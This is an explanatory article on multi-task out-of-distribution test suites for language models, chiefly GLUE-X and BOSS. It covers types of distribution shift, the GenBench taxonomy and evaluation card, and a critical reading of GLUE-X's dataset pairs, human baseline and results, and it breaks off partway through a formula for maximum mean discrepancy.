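# Multi-task out-of-distribution test suites for language models: GLUE-X, BOSS and how to build, use and judge them

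## What these test suites measure and why they were built

A multi-task out-of-distribution test suite is a collection of labelled text datasets for several language tasks. "Out-of-distribution" (OOD) means that the test examples follow a different statistical pattern from the training examples. For each task, researchers train a language model on one dataset, such as product reviews, and test it on others that pose the same task with text from different sources, such as tweets. The suite measures how much the model's performance drops when the source changes.

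*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adds new test sets to GLUE, an established collection of language-understanding tasks. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces BOSS, a suite assembled using its own selection rules. Both papers mainly test models trained separately for each task, but they also test models that receive the task in a prompt.

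### The models and the tasks

A pretrained language model first learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of unlabelled text, without being trained for any particular task. Google's BERT, released in 2018, was trained on roughly 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) at this stage, according to *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020).

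Fine-tuning comes next. A user takes a labelled dataset for one task and continues the training on it. If the dataset has n examples, each a text xᵢ with a label yᵢ, plain fine-tuning searches for the model weights θ that make the average loss as small as possible:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f_θ(xᵢ) is the model's answer and ℓ measures how far that answer is from the label. Plain fine-tuning gives no extra weight to hard examples and adds no altered copies of the texts. Researchers also call it vanilla fine-tuning or empirical risk minimization, and use it as the baseline for any method meant to make a model more robust.

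BOSS consists of five tasks. The examples here are invented.

- Sentiment analysis: decide whether a text is favourable. "The zip broke on the first day" is negative. Some datasets have only the labels positive and negative, others add neutral.
- Toxicity detection: decide whether a comment is abusive. "People like you shouldn't be allowed to vote" would count as toxic in most datasets, though where the line runs depends on who drew it.
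- Natural language inference (NLI): given a premise and a hypothesis, decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. "A man is playing a guitar on stage" entails "A man is making music", contradicts "The man is asleep" and is neutral towards "The man is famous".
- Named entity recognition (NER): find the names in a sentence and sort them by type. In "Marie Curie moved to Paris", the model should mark "Marie" as the beginning of a person's name, "Curie" as its continuation, "Paris" as a location and the other words as outside any name.
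- Extractive question answering: copy the answer to a question out of a passage. Given "The bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work" and the question "When did the bridge open?", the answer is the span "1932".

GLUE-X and BOSS both include sentiment analysis and NLI. The other tasks in GLUE-X also involve judging single sentences or pairs of texts, for example deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases or whether a sentence is grammatical.

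### In-distribution and out-of-distribution scores

A model trains on a source dataset, and its score on a held-out part of that dataset is the in-distribution (ID) score. A shifted test set is a dataset for the same task from another source, used only for testing. The model's score on it is the out-of-distribution (OOD) score. The drop is the ID score minus the OOD score.

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the telephone conversations in MNLI, an NLI dataset with sentence pairs from several genres. The model reached 81.4% accuracy on held-out telephone data, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations, so changing the genre made little difference. In the same study, an LSTM, an older type of neural network, lost over 35% of its performance on new texts when rating how similar two sentences are. The size of the drop therefore depends on both the model and the pair of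 datasets, and a result from one pair is weak evidence about another.

The ID score can overstate how well a model will do on other data, because the held-out part of a dataset shares the quirks of the training part. In MNLI, for example, sentence pairs with a negation word such as "never" tend to carry the label contradiction. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists this regularity among the ways to construct a shift. A model can learn to use the negation word as a shortcut and do well on the held-out part, but its score will fall on a dataset that lacks the regularity.

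The comparison is meaningful only if the shifted test set is kept out of training. Yang and colleagues require that the model see no data from the new source, labelled or unlabelled, whereas domain adaptation allows a model to adjust to the new texts first. The test set can also leak in a subtler way, if a researcher tries twenty training settings and uses their OOD scores to choose the best model. Yu and colleagues point out that neither GLUE-X nor BOSS examines this model selection problem, which designers of image suites have studied at some length.

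### Three ways for a score to fall

Write X for the text and Y for its label. The joint distribution, which describes how often each combination of text and label turns up, splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X) describes which texts occur and how often, and P(Y|X) describes which label a given text receives. Yu and colleagues define distribution shift as any difference between training and test in the joint distribution of texts and labels. This very broad definition covers changes that call for quite different responses.

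To illustrate the difference, suppose a sentiment model is tested on 1,000 held-out film reviews from its source dataset. Most are plainly worded, but some are ironic ("A triumph. I slept beautifully"). The cells show how many reviews the model classifies correctly.

| | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded | 475 of 490 | 380 of 410 | 855 of 900 |
| Ironic | 5 of 10 | 50 of 90 | 55 of 100 |
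| All | 480 of 500 | 430 of 500 | 910 of 1,000 |

The ID score is 91%. Now take the same model, with the same weights, to three other test sets of 1,000 reviews.

On a website where half of the reviews are ironic, the model still gets 95% of the plain reviews right and 55% of the ironic ones. Out of 1,000 reviews, that makes 475 plus 275 correct answers, an OOD score of 75% and a drop of 16 points. The texts are different, but "positive" still means the same thing. This is input shift, known in statistics as covariate shift.

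The next test set has 900 negative reviews out of 1,000, but the positive and negative reviews each look just as they did in the source dataset. The model is right on 96% of the positive reviews and 86% of the negative ones, so it classifies 96 + 774 = 870 reviews correctly, or 87%. The 4-point drop comes from label-proportion shift. The test set has a larger share of negative reviews, which the model was already worse at classifying.

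The last test set keeps the text of the original 1,000 reviews, but a new team has labelled them. The plainly worded reviews include 100 lukewarm ones ("It passes the time"). The old annotators labelled all 100 positive, and the model labelled 95 of them positive and 5 negative. The new team's instructions count lukewarm reviews as negative, so the model loses those 95 correct answers and gains the other 5, which leaves 820 correct answers, or 82%. This is label-rule shift, also known as concept shift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), a paper on estimating class proportions, gives a natural example in which whether a news story counts as local or world news depends on where the newspaper is.

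A 9-point drop looks the same in a results table whether it comes from label-rule shift or input shift, but a drop from label-rule shift is not evidence of weak generalization. A model that had learned the old rule perfectly would fall from 100% to 90% on the relabelled reviews, a larger drop than the flawed model's. Better training on the source dataset would not help, because the two datasets give opposite labels to the same texts.

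Input shift and label-proportion shift are harder to separate. On the website full of irony, the share of positive reviews also falls, from 50% to about 32%, because ironic reviews are mostly negative. In the test set with 900 negative reviews, the share of ironic reviews also rises, from 10% to about 16%. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in *Dive into Deep Learning*, notes that when every input has exactly one correct label, a change in label proportions also satisfies the definition of covariate shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) covers a wider class of shifts that includes both kinds, and shows that any shift in this class amounts to one kind followed by the other.

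Test builders still benefit from distinguishing changes in label proportions from changes in the labelling rule, because label proportions are easy to correct. For most of their sentiment and toxicity datasets, Yuan and colleagues discarded examples until every class was as large as the smallest one. A changed labelling rule has no such simple fix, and test builders can only find it by reading the instructions and the examples.

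In statistics, "label shift" usually means a change in label proportions. Yuan and colleagues use the term for a different problem. Some NLI datasets have only two classes, so a model trained on them may never learn to tell "neutral" from "contradiction".

### From single dataset pairs to suites

Before 2022 most researchers who wanted to test robustness picked a dataset pair themselves. Yuan and colleagues surveyed 25 works on OOD robustness, which they drew from the references of two overview papers. Of these, 19 cover only one of the five BOSS tasks, five cover two and one covers three. (The tally ignores other tasks, so GLUE-X, which is among the 25, appears with two tasks instead of eight.)

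Even within a task, research groups chose different training and test sets. For sentiment, one group trained on IMDb film reviews and tested on Amazon, Yelp and SemEval data; another trained on the short film reviews of SST-2 and tested on IMDb. For NLI, several groups trained on MNLI, but some tested on HANS, a set built to expose shortcuts, and others on SNLI, which has image captions as premises. If one group reports a drop of 3 points and another a drop of 20, a reader can't tell whether the difference comes from the method or the test set.

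In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues had already tested more broadly than most, using seven datasets across four kinds of task (sentiment, NLI, reading comprehension and sentence similarity). They either split a dataset by genre or product category or paired two similar datasets, and concluded that pretrained models were "moderately robust". Yang and colleagues describe GLUE-X as the first attempt at a unified benchmark for OOD robustness in language models, but the 2020 study was already a multi-task benchmark. GLUE-X is broader, with more tasks and a human baseline.

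Researchers at Westlake University, Microsoft Research Asia and other institutions released GLUE-X as a preprint in 2022 and published it in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2023. They kept the training data of eight GLUE tasks and added test sets from other sources, 15 according to the preprint and 13 according to the published abstract (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). They say they covered many tasks because evaluations on one or a few miss the limitations of models and lead to inflated accuracy. They support this with citations rather than an experiment of their own, but one of their results is also evidence for testing on many tasks. The model with the best average out-of-distribution score came first on only four of the eight tasks, so a study of one task could easily have ranked a different model first.

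BOSS followed in June 2023, and Yuan and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS that year. It has 20 datasets: one source dataset and three shifted test sets for each of five tasks. They argued that the usual dataset pairs were too easy, which made models look more robust than they were, and that GLUE-X had the same weakness because its datasets were chosen for their popularity. They therefore wrote a selection procedure that favours test sets whose texts differ from the source and on which a model's performance falls noticeably. An obvious objection is that selecting test sets for large performance drops guarantees that the suite will show them.

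The two suites even disagree about which dataset should be the source. GLUE-X has models learn sentiment from SST-2 and tests them on Amazon reviews, among others; in BOSS they learn from Amazon reviews and SST is one of the test sets. There is no neutral "sentiment robustness" for both to measure, and much depends on how the builder of a test makes and defends a series of decisions. In working order these are:

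1. State which kind of generalization the test is about, for example to new topics, new genres or later dates.
2. Choose the source datasets and the shifted test sets, either by extending an existing benchmark, as in GLUE-X, or by ranking candidates on distance and difficulty, as in BOSS.
3. Check that the labels mean the same thing in both datasets of each pair.
4. Measure the ID and OOD scores, and report the drop in a form that others can compare.
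5. Go back to the earlier, informally chosen pairs and judge whether they made models look more or less robust than they were.
6. Compare robustness methods with plain fine-tuning on the same data.
7. Find out whether adversarial tests, which use texts that someone has edited or selected to make a model fail, can stand in for natural shifts.
8. Decide what the suite can measure in a large language model that receives the task in a prompt. Such a model has no source dataset in the old sense, and as Yuan and colleagues concede, it may have met the test sets during pretraining.

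## Stating which kind of generalization is tested

"Generalizes well" can mean that a model copes with misspelt web posts after training on edited text, or that it understands new combinations of familiar words as people do. Testing these abilities takes different data, so a builder has to decide which one the suite will test before choosing datasets.

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) provides a vocabulary for stating that decision. It describes each natural language processing (NLP) experiment on five axes: its motivation, the type of generalization, the type of shift, the source of the shift, and the stage of training at which the shift occurs.

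### The five axes

The motivation for a test determines what a failure means. Researchers with a practical motivation want to know where they can use a model, for example whether a translation system trained on edited text still works on noisy online posts. Those with a cognitive motivation compare models with people, or use models to form hypotheses about human language. Those with an intrinsic motivation want to know whether the model has learned the task itself. For example, a model that has learned what entailment is should recognize it in any NLI dataset. The remaining motivation is fairness, as when researchers check whether a model works as well on African-American English as on Standard American English.

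If a model fails on HANS, the NLI set built to expose shortcuts, a researcher with an intrinsic motivation can conclude that the model has not learned entailment. A company that wants to use the model also needs to know how often sentences like those in HANS appear in its own texts, which the HANS score does not measure.

Hupkes and colleagues distinguish six types of generalization:

- Compositional: the model combines elements it already knows. After learning "walk", "jump" and "walk twice", it should be able to carry out "jump twice".
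- Structural: the model handles new grammatical forms, whatever they mean. One such test comes from psycholinguistics and has the model inflect invented words.
- Across tasks: one model takes on several tasks, for instance by answering prompts without further training.
- Across languages: researchers fine-tune a multilingual model on English labels and test it in other languages. A multilingual version of BERT coped well with new scripts but had trouble with pairs such as English and Japanese, which order their words differently.
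- Across domains: the topic, genre or period of the texts changes. A sentiment model trained on reviews of existing products has to judge reviews of newly launched ones.
- Robustness: the model ignores regularities that hold only in its training data. A toxicity classifier that has mostly seen the word "gay" in abusive comments should still accept "I am a gay man".

The shift axis uses the two factors from the previous section, P(X) and P(Y|X). "Covariate shift" means the same as before, but Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for label-rule shift, a third meaning of the term besides changed label proportions and missing classes. In their example, "it doesn't run" can receive different sentiment labels in a review of software and a review of mascara. A model can't get both right from these words alone, but it can if every text begins with the name of its domain. The two reviews are then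 different inputs, so the problem becomes covariate shift.

In a full shift, both factors change, for instance when researchers pretrain a model on music and then train it on language. Hupkes and colleagues also use the label "assumed shift" for cases where researchers claim to test generalization but neither check how the test data differ from the training data nor rely on earlier work that did.

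The source axis records how much control the researchers have. Hupkes and colleagues imagine one large pool of data in which each example has a text x, a label y and some property τ, such as its length. A rule f uses τ to decide which examples go into the test:

P_test(x, y) = P_base(x, y | f_test(τ) = true)

Researchers have different amounts of control over the pool of examples and the rule that divides it into training and test data. If they use two datasets that other people collected separately, the shift is naturally occurring and they control neither. If they artificially split one existing corpus, say by training on sentences of up to 20 words and testing on longer ones, they control only the rule. In a generated shift, one dataset is natural and the other is built for the purpose, as with HANS. Fully generated data, such as the artificial commands in SCAN, give researchers control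 over both the pool and the rule.

The last axis, the locus, is the stage at which the shift occurs. The shift can be between training and test data, whether or not the model was pretrained first. It can also be between pretraining and later training data, as when researchers adapt a general translation system to a new domain and test it on that domain. If the model gets no further training, the shift is between pretraining and test data. An experiment with shifts at several stages has multiple loci.

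### Common and rare combinations

Hupkes and colleagues applied these categories to papers from the ACL Anthology, an archive of NLP research. They selected papers whose title or abstract contained a form of "generalize" or "generalization". The preprint covers 449 papers with 619 experiments. The version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (October 2023) covers over 700 experiments, according to the abstract on the website of GenBench, the project behind the taxonomy.

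In the preprint's sample, practical motivations were by far the most common, and fairness accounted for only 3%. Generalization across domains was the most frequent type, at more than 30%. The vast majority of experiments involved covariate shift, almost half used naturally occurring shifts, and most tested the shift between training or fine-tuning data and test data. GLUE-X and BOSS therefore fall in the most heavily studied part of the field. However, the keyword search probably missed some work because researchers who study several languages often write "transfer" instead of "generalization". Hupkes and colleagues suspect that they also undercounted fairness studies.

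In the experiments GenBench surveyed, researchers mostly tested compositional generalization on fully generated data. They rarely used such data to test robustness or generalization across languages or tasks. Generalization across tasks was the only kind often tested in experiments on the shift from pretraining to later training or testing. None of the experiments on structural generalization were about fairness.

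Hupkes and colleagues also found mismatches between studies' aims and methods. More than 20% of the practically motivated studies used artificially split or fully generated data, and it is unclear how far such results apply to models in use. Practical reasons were the most common motivation for studying compositional generalization, although Hupkes and colleagues know of little evidence that compositional models do better on natural language tasks. They found very few studies that directly compare sources of shift, for instance by testing whether results on generated data predict results on natural data.

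### Filling in the card

Hupkes and colleagues designed an evaluation card to make researchers state these choices. The card is a small grid with a row for each axis and a box for each value. Researchers assign each experiment a symbol, put it in every box that applies and print the card in their paper. The card has no box for multiple shifts or loci, because an experiment's symbol can go in several boxes.

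The table below shows one reasonable way to fill in the card for three tests. The last column describes a test in which someone prompts a commercial model with the test texts without knowing what was in its pretraining data.

| | GLUE-X | BOSS | Prompted model, pretraining data unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Practical | Practical | Practical |
| Type | Domain, robustness | Domain, robustness | Unknown |
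| Shift type | Covariate | Covariate | Assumed |
| Source | Naturally occurring; generated for test sets built to make models fail | Naturally occurring; generated for test sets built to make models fail | Unknown |
| Locus | Fine-tuning to test; pretraining to fine-tuning when comparing pretrained models | Fine-tuning to test; pretraining to fine-tuning when comparing pretrained models | Pretraining to test |

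GLUE-X and BOSS receive the same marks on the card, even though the BOSS paper criticizes GLUE-X for being too easy. The disagreement is about how far the test texts should be from the training texts, which the card does not record. Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge this gap, noting that two shifts of the same type can differ greatly in size and that this may greatly affect how hard the test is. A builder has to report the distance separately.

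GLUE-X and BOSS each need two labels for the type of generalization they test, because their tasks differ. Going from product reviews to film reviews is a change of domain. Hupkes and colleagues classify a model's failure to generalize from one NLI dataset to another under robustness, since the cause often lies in how annotators wrote the examples.

The covariate mark doesn't rule out label-rule shift. Hupkes and colleagues follow the common assumption that a change of domain is a covariate shift. They note that such a change can alter the labels too, but they still count it as covariate as long as the task stays the same. A builder can therefore mark a shift as covariate without having read either dataset's annotation guidelines.

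The extra mark for the locus comes from comparing models. If one pretrained model beats another on film reviews after the same fine-tuning, the reason may be that it saw more film reviews in pretraining. The experiment then measures the effect of both pretraining and fine-tuning, and Hupkes and colleagues classify such comparisons under multiple loci.

For the prompted model, two rows cannot be settled. The type of generalization is a guess, because nobody outside the company can tell whether film reviews are a new domain for the model. The shift source describes how two bodies of data came to differ, and only one of them is available here. "Assumed" is the only defensible entry for the shift type, and there may be no shift at all if the test set was in the pretraining data. Hupkes and colleagues found that assumed shifts mostly occur in this setting. The share of assumed shifts had grown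 over the previous five years, which they consider a move in the wrong direction.

Hupkes and colleagues treat in-context learning, in which a model works from solved examples in its prompt and its weights stay the same, as a case without training data. The card therefore has no box for a shift between the prompt and the test. If the examples are Amazon reviews and the test texts come from SST, however, a researcher can still inspect both and describe the shift, much as in a fine-tuning experiment.

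Hupkes and colleagues suggest learning from experiments on people, whose earlier experience researchers can't control either. A psychologist who asks someone to inflect an invented word can be almost certain that the person has never inflected it before. This is less certain with a language model, because its training texts may include the invented words from published tests. Hupkes and colleagues also mention the more provocative view that a model trained on enough English text will mostly receive inputs close to its training data, so its users need little generalization. They don't take a side, but they think researchers who hold this view should say so and explain why.

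### Other ways to divide shifts

*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides tests by three research traditions. Tests for domain generalization use existing datasets from other genres or groups of people. Tests for dataset biases use new or filtered examples in which a shortcut fails. Tests for adversarial robustness use texts edited until a particular model gets them wrong.

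They treat all three as covariate shift, but the traditions produce different kinds of scores. In the first two, researchers test every model on the same examples and report ordinary measures such as accuracy. In the third, an adversarial attack generates different test texts for each model, and researchers report how often it succeeds and how many queries it needs. The test set is fixed only if they reuse the texts that fooled one model to test others. The card doesn't record this difference, because hand-built sets like HANS and adversarial examples both count as generated shifts.

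The OoDBench+ framework offers another division, into two categories that Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking GA2Ms*. In diversity shift, the test data come from a region the model never saw in training, but the process that generates the data stays the same. In correlation shift, a misleading regularity from the training data weakens or reverses.

In a hypothetical NLI training set, 800 of the 1,000 pairs whose hypothesis contains "never" are contradictions. In the test set, only 300 of 1,000 such pairs are. Every pair has the label that a careful reader would give it, so P(Y|X) is unchanged and the shift is covariate. It is also a correlation shift, because the association between "never" and contradiction has changed. A model that relies on this word alone will fall from 80% to 30% accuracy on these pairs. A test set of legal contracts full of terms absent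 from the training data also involves a covariate shift, but there the difficulty is unfamiliar text. Training on more varied documents might help with the contracts, but it would do little about "never" if the word went with contradiction just as often in the new documents.

Li and colleagues express the idea of a misleading regularity in a formula for the training texts:

P₀(X) = Σ_y P₀(g(X)|y) P₀(b(X)|y) P₀(y)

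Here g(X) denotes features that are informative about the label in any dataset, and b(X) denotes biased features, which are informative only in the training data. The formula assumes that g(X) and b(X) are independent given the label. In the NLI example, "never" belongs to b(X), and how often it appears under each label differs between the training and test sets.

Li and colleagues also describe a distinction that Arora and colleagues (2021) draw between semantic and background features. A feature s is irrelevant to a task if it is equally common under every label, so that P(s|y) = P(s). Semantic features are relevant across the true distribution of texts, whereas background features, such as writing style, are not. People express sentiment differently in tweets and film reviews, so moving between them changes semantic features and usually the style as well.

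This separates unfamiliar evidence for the label from an unfamiliar style, both of which can count as diversity shift. On the other hand, it puts a reversed shortcut and a new style together, since both involve background features. Applied to three tests, the divisions give:

| Test | Shift type | Diversity or correlation | Background or semantic | Research tradition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From film reviews to tweets | Covariate | Mainly diversity | Both | Domain generalization |
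| From MNLI to HANS | Covariate | Correlation | Background | Dataset biases |
| From film reviews to the same reviews with typos chosen to fool a model | Covariate | Diversity | Semantic | Adversarial robustness |

The typos count as semantic because they can turn a telling word like "wonderful" into one the model has never seen.

"Covariate shift" describes every row, so a builder should state the test's purpose more specifically, in sentences a critic can check. A builder could write, "We want to know whether a sentiment model fine-tuned on film reviews can be used on tweets. Style, topics and ways of expressing sentiment change, but the labels should keep their meaning. We did not choose texts because a particular model got them wrong."

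These divisions don't cover cases where a builder has no labels for the new texts. Yu and colleagues classify evaluation methods by the test data they require. With labelled data, as in GLUE-X and BOSS, researchers can measure performance directly. With unlabelled data, they can only predict it, for instance from the model's confidence or how often several models agree. Without any test data, they must look for properties of the model or its training data that tend to correlate with good generalization.

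### Whether the categories have changed the tests

Dimitriadis and colleagues designed a test for diversity shift only, so the relation between inputs and outputs had to stay the same. They used tables of numbers instead of text. From each of 40 datasets, they held out a compact, connected region as the test set and trained on the rest. An automatic search moved the region to make the test progressively harder. Their own model, which adds up smooth curves, lost less performance on these regions than LightGBM, a strong method based on decision trees (p = 0.006). Because the training and test data came from the same dataset, a change in labelling instructions could not explain the drop. However, the search looked for hard regions, so the size of the drop does not show how much performance a user would typically lose.

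For language, GenBench tried to bring about such a change through workshops and a shared collection of tests. Its plans for the first workshop proposed a common platform with a leaderboard, for which a wide community would create and select the tests. Participants in the collaborative benchmarking task submitted a dataset or task with a paper that explained and evaluated it. Under the 2024 rules, tasks from accepted papers were to go into a common repository. GenBench also asked authors to add an evaluation card, but otherwise set no strict requirements beyond the paper template. An author could therefore design a test first and classify it afterwards.

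The first GenBench workshop took place in Singapore in December 2023, with 11 archival papers in the main track (GenBench, *Message from the Organisers*, 2023). The second took place in Miami in November 2024, and GenBench again invited benchmarking tasks as well as regular papers. The papers covered much more than shifts between datasets. In the 2023 proceedings, Saini, Pal and colleagues questioned whether models that extract relations from text really reach F1 scores of 90% (F1 combines the share of given answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that are found). In the 2024 proceedings, Dubey examined whether it is fair to pretrain a model on the unlabelled test texts before a comparison that uses few labelled examples.

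The project seems to have become less active since then. The ACL Anthology's page for *The workshop on generalisation (benchmarking) in NLP (GenBench)* lists 19 papers for 2023 and 14 for 2024, but no edition for 2025 or 2026. The latest news item on GenBench's home page is from July 2024. This is only weak evidence that the work has stopped, since neither page has a notice that it has ended and researchers can use the cards without a workshop.

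There is still little evidence that the taxonomy has changed how people design tests with text datasets. Hupkes and colleagues intended it for planning new studies as well as classifying old ones, but they acknowledge that it comes with no standard data or testing procedures, so a builder who has completed the classification still has to choose the datasets.

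## Extending an existing benchmark with shifted test sets: GLUE-X

The simplest way to build a suite is to keep an existing benchmark's training data and add test sets from other sources. Anyone who has fine-tuned a model on the benchmark can then test its robustness without retraining it. Yang and colleagues did this with GLUE.

GLUE covers nine tasks, and researchers usually report the result as one average. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reasonably criticizes this average for containing no information about uncertainty or robustness. By the time GLUE-X was published, more than 20 models had also overtaken the human baseline on the GLUE leaderboard, so it made sense to test whether they would still do so on texts from other sources.

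### Pairing the datasets

Yang and colleagues required each shifted test set to have the same types of label as its source dataset. The published version has these pairs:

| Task | Source dataset | Shifted test sets (number of examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | SST-2 | IMDB (50,000), Yelp (598,000), Amazon (4,000,000), Flipkart (205,041) |
| Is the sentence grammatical? | CoLA | Grammar Test (304,277) |
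| How similar are two sentences? | STS-B | SICK (9,840) |
| NLI with three labels | MNLI, matched genres | MNLI, mismatched genres (9,832), SNLI (570,152), SICK (9,840) |
| Does the sentence answer the question? | QNLI | NewsQA, converted (119,525) |
| NLI with two labels | RTE | SciTail (26,527), HANS (60,000) |
| Are two news sentences paraphrases? | MRPC | QQP (404,276), Twitter (16,777) |
| Are two questions paraphrases? | QQP | MRPC (4,076), Twitter (16,777) |

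That makes 16 pairs from 14 datasets, since SICK and the Twitter set each serve two tasks. Neither of the published counts, 15 and 13, matches the table.

Yang and colleagues left out the ninth GLUE task, WNLI, because it has too little in-distribution data. Its sentence pairs depend on what a pronoun refers to. The problem is presumably the training set, since the shifted texts would have come from elsewhere anyway. If a model can't learn the task from the source dataset, its drop on other data means little.

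Yang and colleagues had to convert some datasets. They recast NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, in the format of QNLI, and rounded the similarity scores in SICK to whole numbers from 0 to 4. For CoLA, they made a new dataset, the Grammar Test, from multiple-choice questions in Chinese high-school English exams. They filled the gap in each question with one of the options and labelled the result acceptable if the option was correct and unacceptable if not. One unacceptable example is "Is there a post office near here? Yes, there isn't."

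This is an easy way to get 300,000 labelled examples, but the labels only show whether an answer matches the exam's answer key. CoLA's sentences come mostly from linguistics publications, where linguists judge whether a sentence is possible in English at all. An exam option can be wrong because it doesn't fit the meaning. Yang and colleagues also give an example of an acceptable text that joins two full sentences with a comma, which many teachers would correct.

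Requiring the same label types is generally a weak filter. In an early version of the preprint, Yang and colleagues used RTE, MRPC and QQP as test sets for one another because all three have two labels. But RTE tests entailment, while MRPC and QQP test paraphrase. "A dog is asleep on the sofa" entails "A dog is asleep", but the sentences are not paraphrases, so a model that had learned entailment perfectly would lose points on such pairs in a paraphrase test.

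The published version replaced most of these pairs with SciTail and Twitter. RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on QQP scored 59.43 on the old test sets and 76.11 on the new ones. The model's average drop across the suite shrank from 24.83% to 18.46% of its ID score. Not all of this reduction comes from the better pairs, because Yang and colleagues also added a task, enlarged the test sets and changed how they averaged. Still, the first version made the model look considerably less robust. MRPC and QQP remain test sets for each other, although they define a paraphrase somewhat differently.

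The larger test sets take much longer to run. The early version of GLUE-X capped them at 6,000 examples, and testing the model BERT-large took about 4 hours on a single graphics processor. With the full datasets it took 240 hours, more than half the time needed for training. The extra examples add little precision, since 6,000 random examples already give a margin of error of about one percentage point either way for a model with 80% accuracy. A builder who wants others to use a suite would do better to publish a fixed sample.

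### The human baseline

A drop in a model's performance is easier to interpret if people have been tested on the same change of source. Yang and colleagues hired annotators through a crowdsourcing company, all with an undergraduate degree in English or a PhD from an English-speaking country. The annotators read basic instructions and a few examples from the source dataset, then labelled 1,000 items from each shifted test set. Ten people labelled each item in SICK, and two labelled each item in the other test sets. The average agreement between annotators was 0.857.

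Yang and colleagues describe this as the same setting as the models'. Annotators and models do both work from the source dataset and are tested on the new one without preparation. But a model is trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the annotators saw a few, and an English graduate has already read plenty of product reviews and tweets.

The human baseline is also a rough check for label-rule shift. If people who follow the source dataset's instructions disagree with the test set's labels, the two datasets may have different rules. The texts could also be hard, or the original annotators careless, so a low human score is a reason to read the examples. High agreement between the baseline annotators doesn't show that the rules match, because they can all apply the source dataset's rule consistently and still contradict the test set's labels.

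Two averages for human performance are in circulation. Yang and colleagues give 81.3 in the introduction of a preprint version and 80.1 in the published one. The difference comes from three tasks:

| | RTE | MRPC | QQP | Average of all eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set of human scores | 83.47 | 84.70 | 85.43 | 81.31 |
| The other set | 86.53 | 79.31 | 78.46 | 80.14 |

The published paper includes both sets and lists 80.14 as the average of each, though the first averages 81.31. According to a footnote, the human scores for these three tasks were still being adjusted. The stated human lead of 6.69 points over the best model also seems to be left over from the first set, since 81.31 minus the model's 74.62 is 6.69. With 80.14, the lead is 5.52 points.

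### How far the models fell

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned 19 pretrained models on each source dataset, chose the training settings by ID performance and tested the models on the shifted sets. Every model did worse on the shifted sets, by 20.05% of its ID score on average. The drops ranged from 16.33% for ELECTRA-large, the best model overall, to 22.88% for the smallest GPT-2. They also prompted GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and, for one task, compared full fine-tuning with training only the last layer.

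ELECTRA-large fell from an average of 89.18 to 74.62, but the drop was very uneven:

| Source dataset | ELECTRA-large, ID | ELECTRA-large, OOD | Drop in points | Humans, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97.25 | 94.67 | 2.6 | 92.36 |
| STS-B | 88.06 | 81.14 | 6.9 | 80.28 |
| RTE | 88.45 | 78.74 | 9.7 | 86.53 |
| MNLI | 89.29 | 76.94 | 12.4 | 84.13 |
| QQP | 89.84 | 77.24 | 12.6 | 78.46 |
| QNLI | 93.65 | 80.44 | 13.2 | 81.10 |
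| MRPC | 92.60 | 69.96 | 22.6 | 79.31 |
| CoLA | 74.33 | 37.85 | 36.5 | 58.98 |
| Average | 89.18 | 74.62 | 14.6 | 80.14 |

CoLA accounts for almost a third of ELECTRA-large's average drop, which would be 11.4 points without it instead of 14.6. It also accounts for nearly half of the human lead. Over the other seven tasks, humans average 83.2 and ELECTRA-large 79.9. The conclusion that models are far behind people therefore depends heavily on a test set made from exam questions, which GLUE scores with a correlation coefficient rather than accuracy.

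Humans score higher than the best model for each task on five of the eight tasks (MNLI, RTE, MRPC, QQP and CoLA). This holds with either set of human scores, but some of the differences are small. On QNLI, the best model, T5-large, is 0.6 points ahead of the annotators, who labelled only 1,000 items. An accuracy of about 80% on 1,000 items has a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points either way, so the difference is too small to show which is better. The human lead on QQP is 1.2 points with one set of human scores and 8.2 with the other.

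The models' lead on sentiment is more solid, at 94.67 against the English graduates' 92.36, but it needn't mean that they understand reviews better. The labels in review datasets usually come from the reviewer's star rating, and a careful reader of the text can disagree with that rating.

Human scores also appear to drop less when the source changes. The average falls from 87.10 to 80.14, or about 8%, which is half the relative drop of ELECTRA-large. But Yang and colleagues describe annotation only for the shifted sets and don't explain where the 87.10 comes from. If different people produced that score under different instructions, part of the human drop comes from differences between annotators.

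Yang and colleagues conclude that the type of model has more influence on robustness than its size. The three T5 models support this, since those with 738, 223 and 61 million parameters lose 16.98%, 18.47% and 18.57%. ALBERT-base also has less than a fifth of DistilBERT-base's parameters but scores higher on the shifted sets. ELECTRA fits the conclusion poorly. The large version loses 16.33% and the base version 21.11%, a wider gap than between ELECTRA-large and most other large models. Differences in type also include differences in pretraining. RoBERTa has essentially the same architecture as BERT and differs mainly in how it was pretrained, yet RoBERTa-large loses 18.46% and BERT-large 20.97%. Pretraining could therefore explain the results at least as well as model type.

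### Measuring distance after the fact

Yang and colleagues used two measures of how much the shifted texts differ from the source texts, but applied them only after choosing the datasets.

The first measure is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They drew equally large samples of sentences from both datasets and used a pretrained model such as RoBERTa-base to turn each sentence into a list of numbers that reflects its content. Let x₁, ..., x_m be these representations for the source dataset and z₁, ..., z_n those for the test set. A function k, called a kernel, gives a high value to two similar representations. Then

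MMD² = [1/(m(m−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(zᵢ, zⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σ_{i,j} k(xᵢ, zⱼ)

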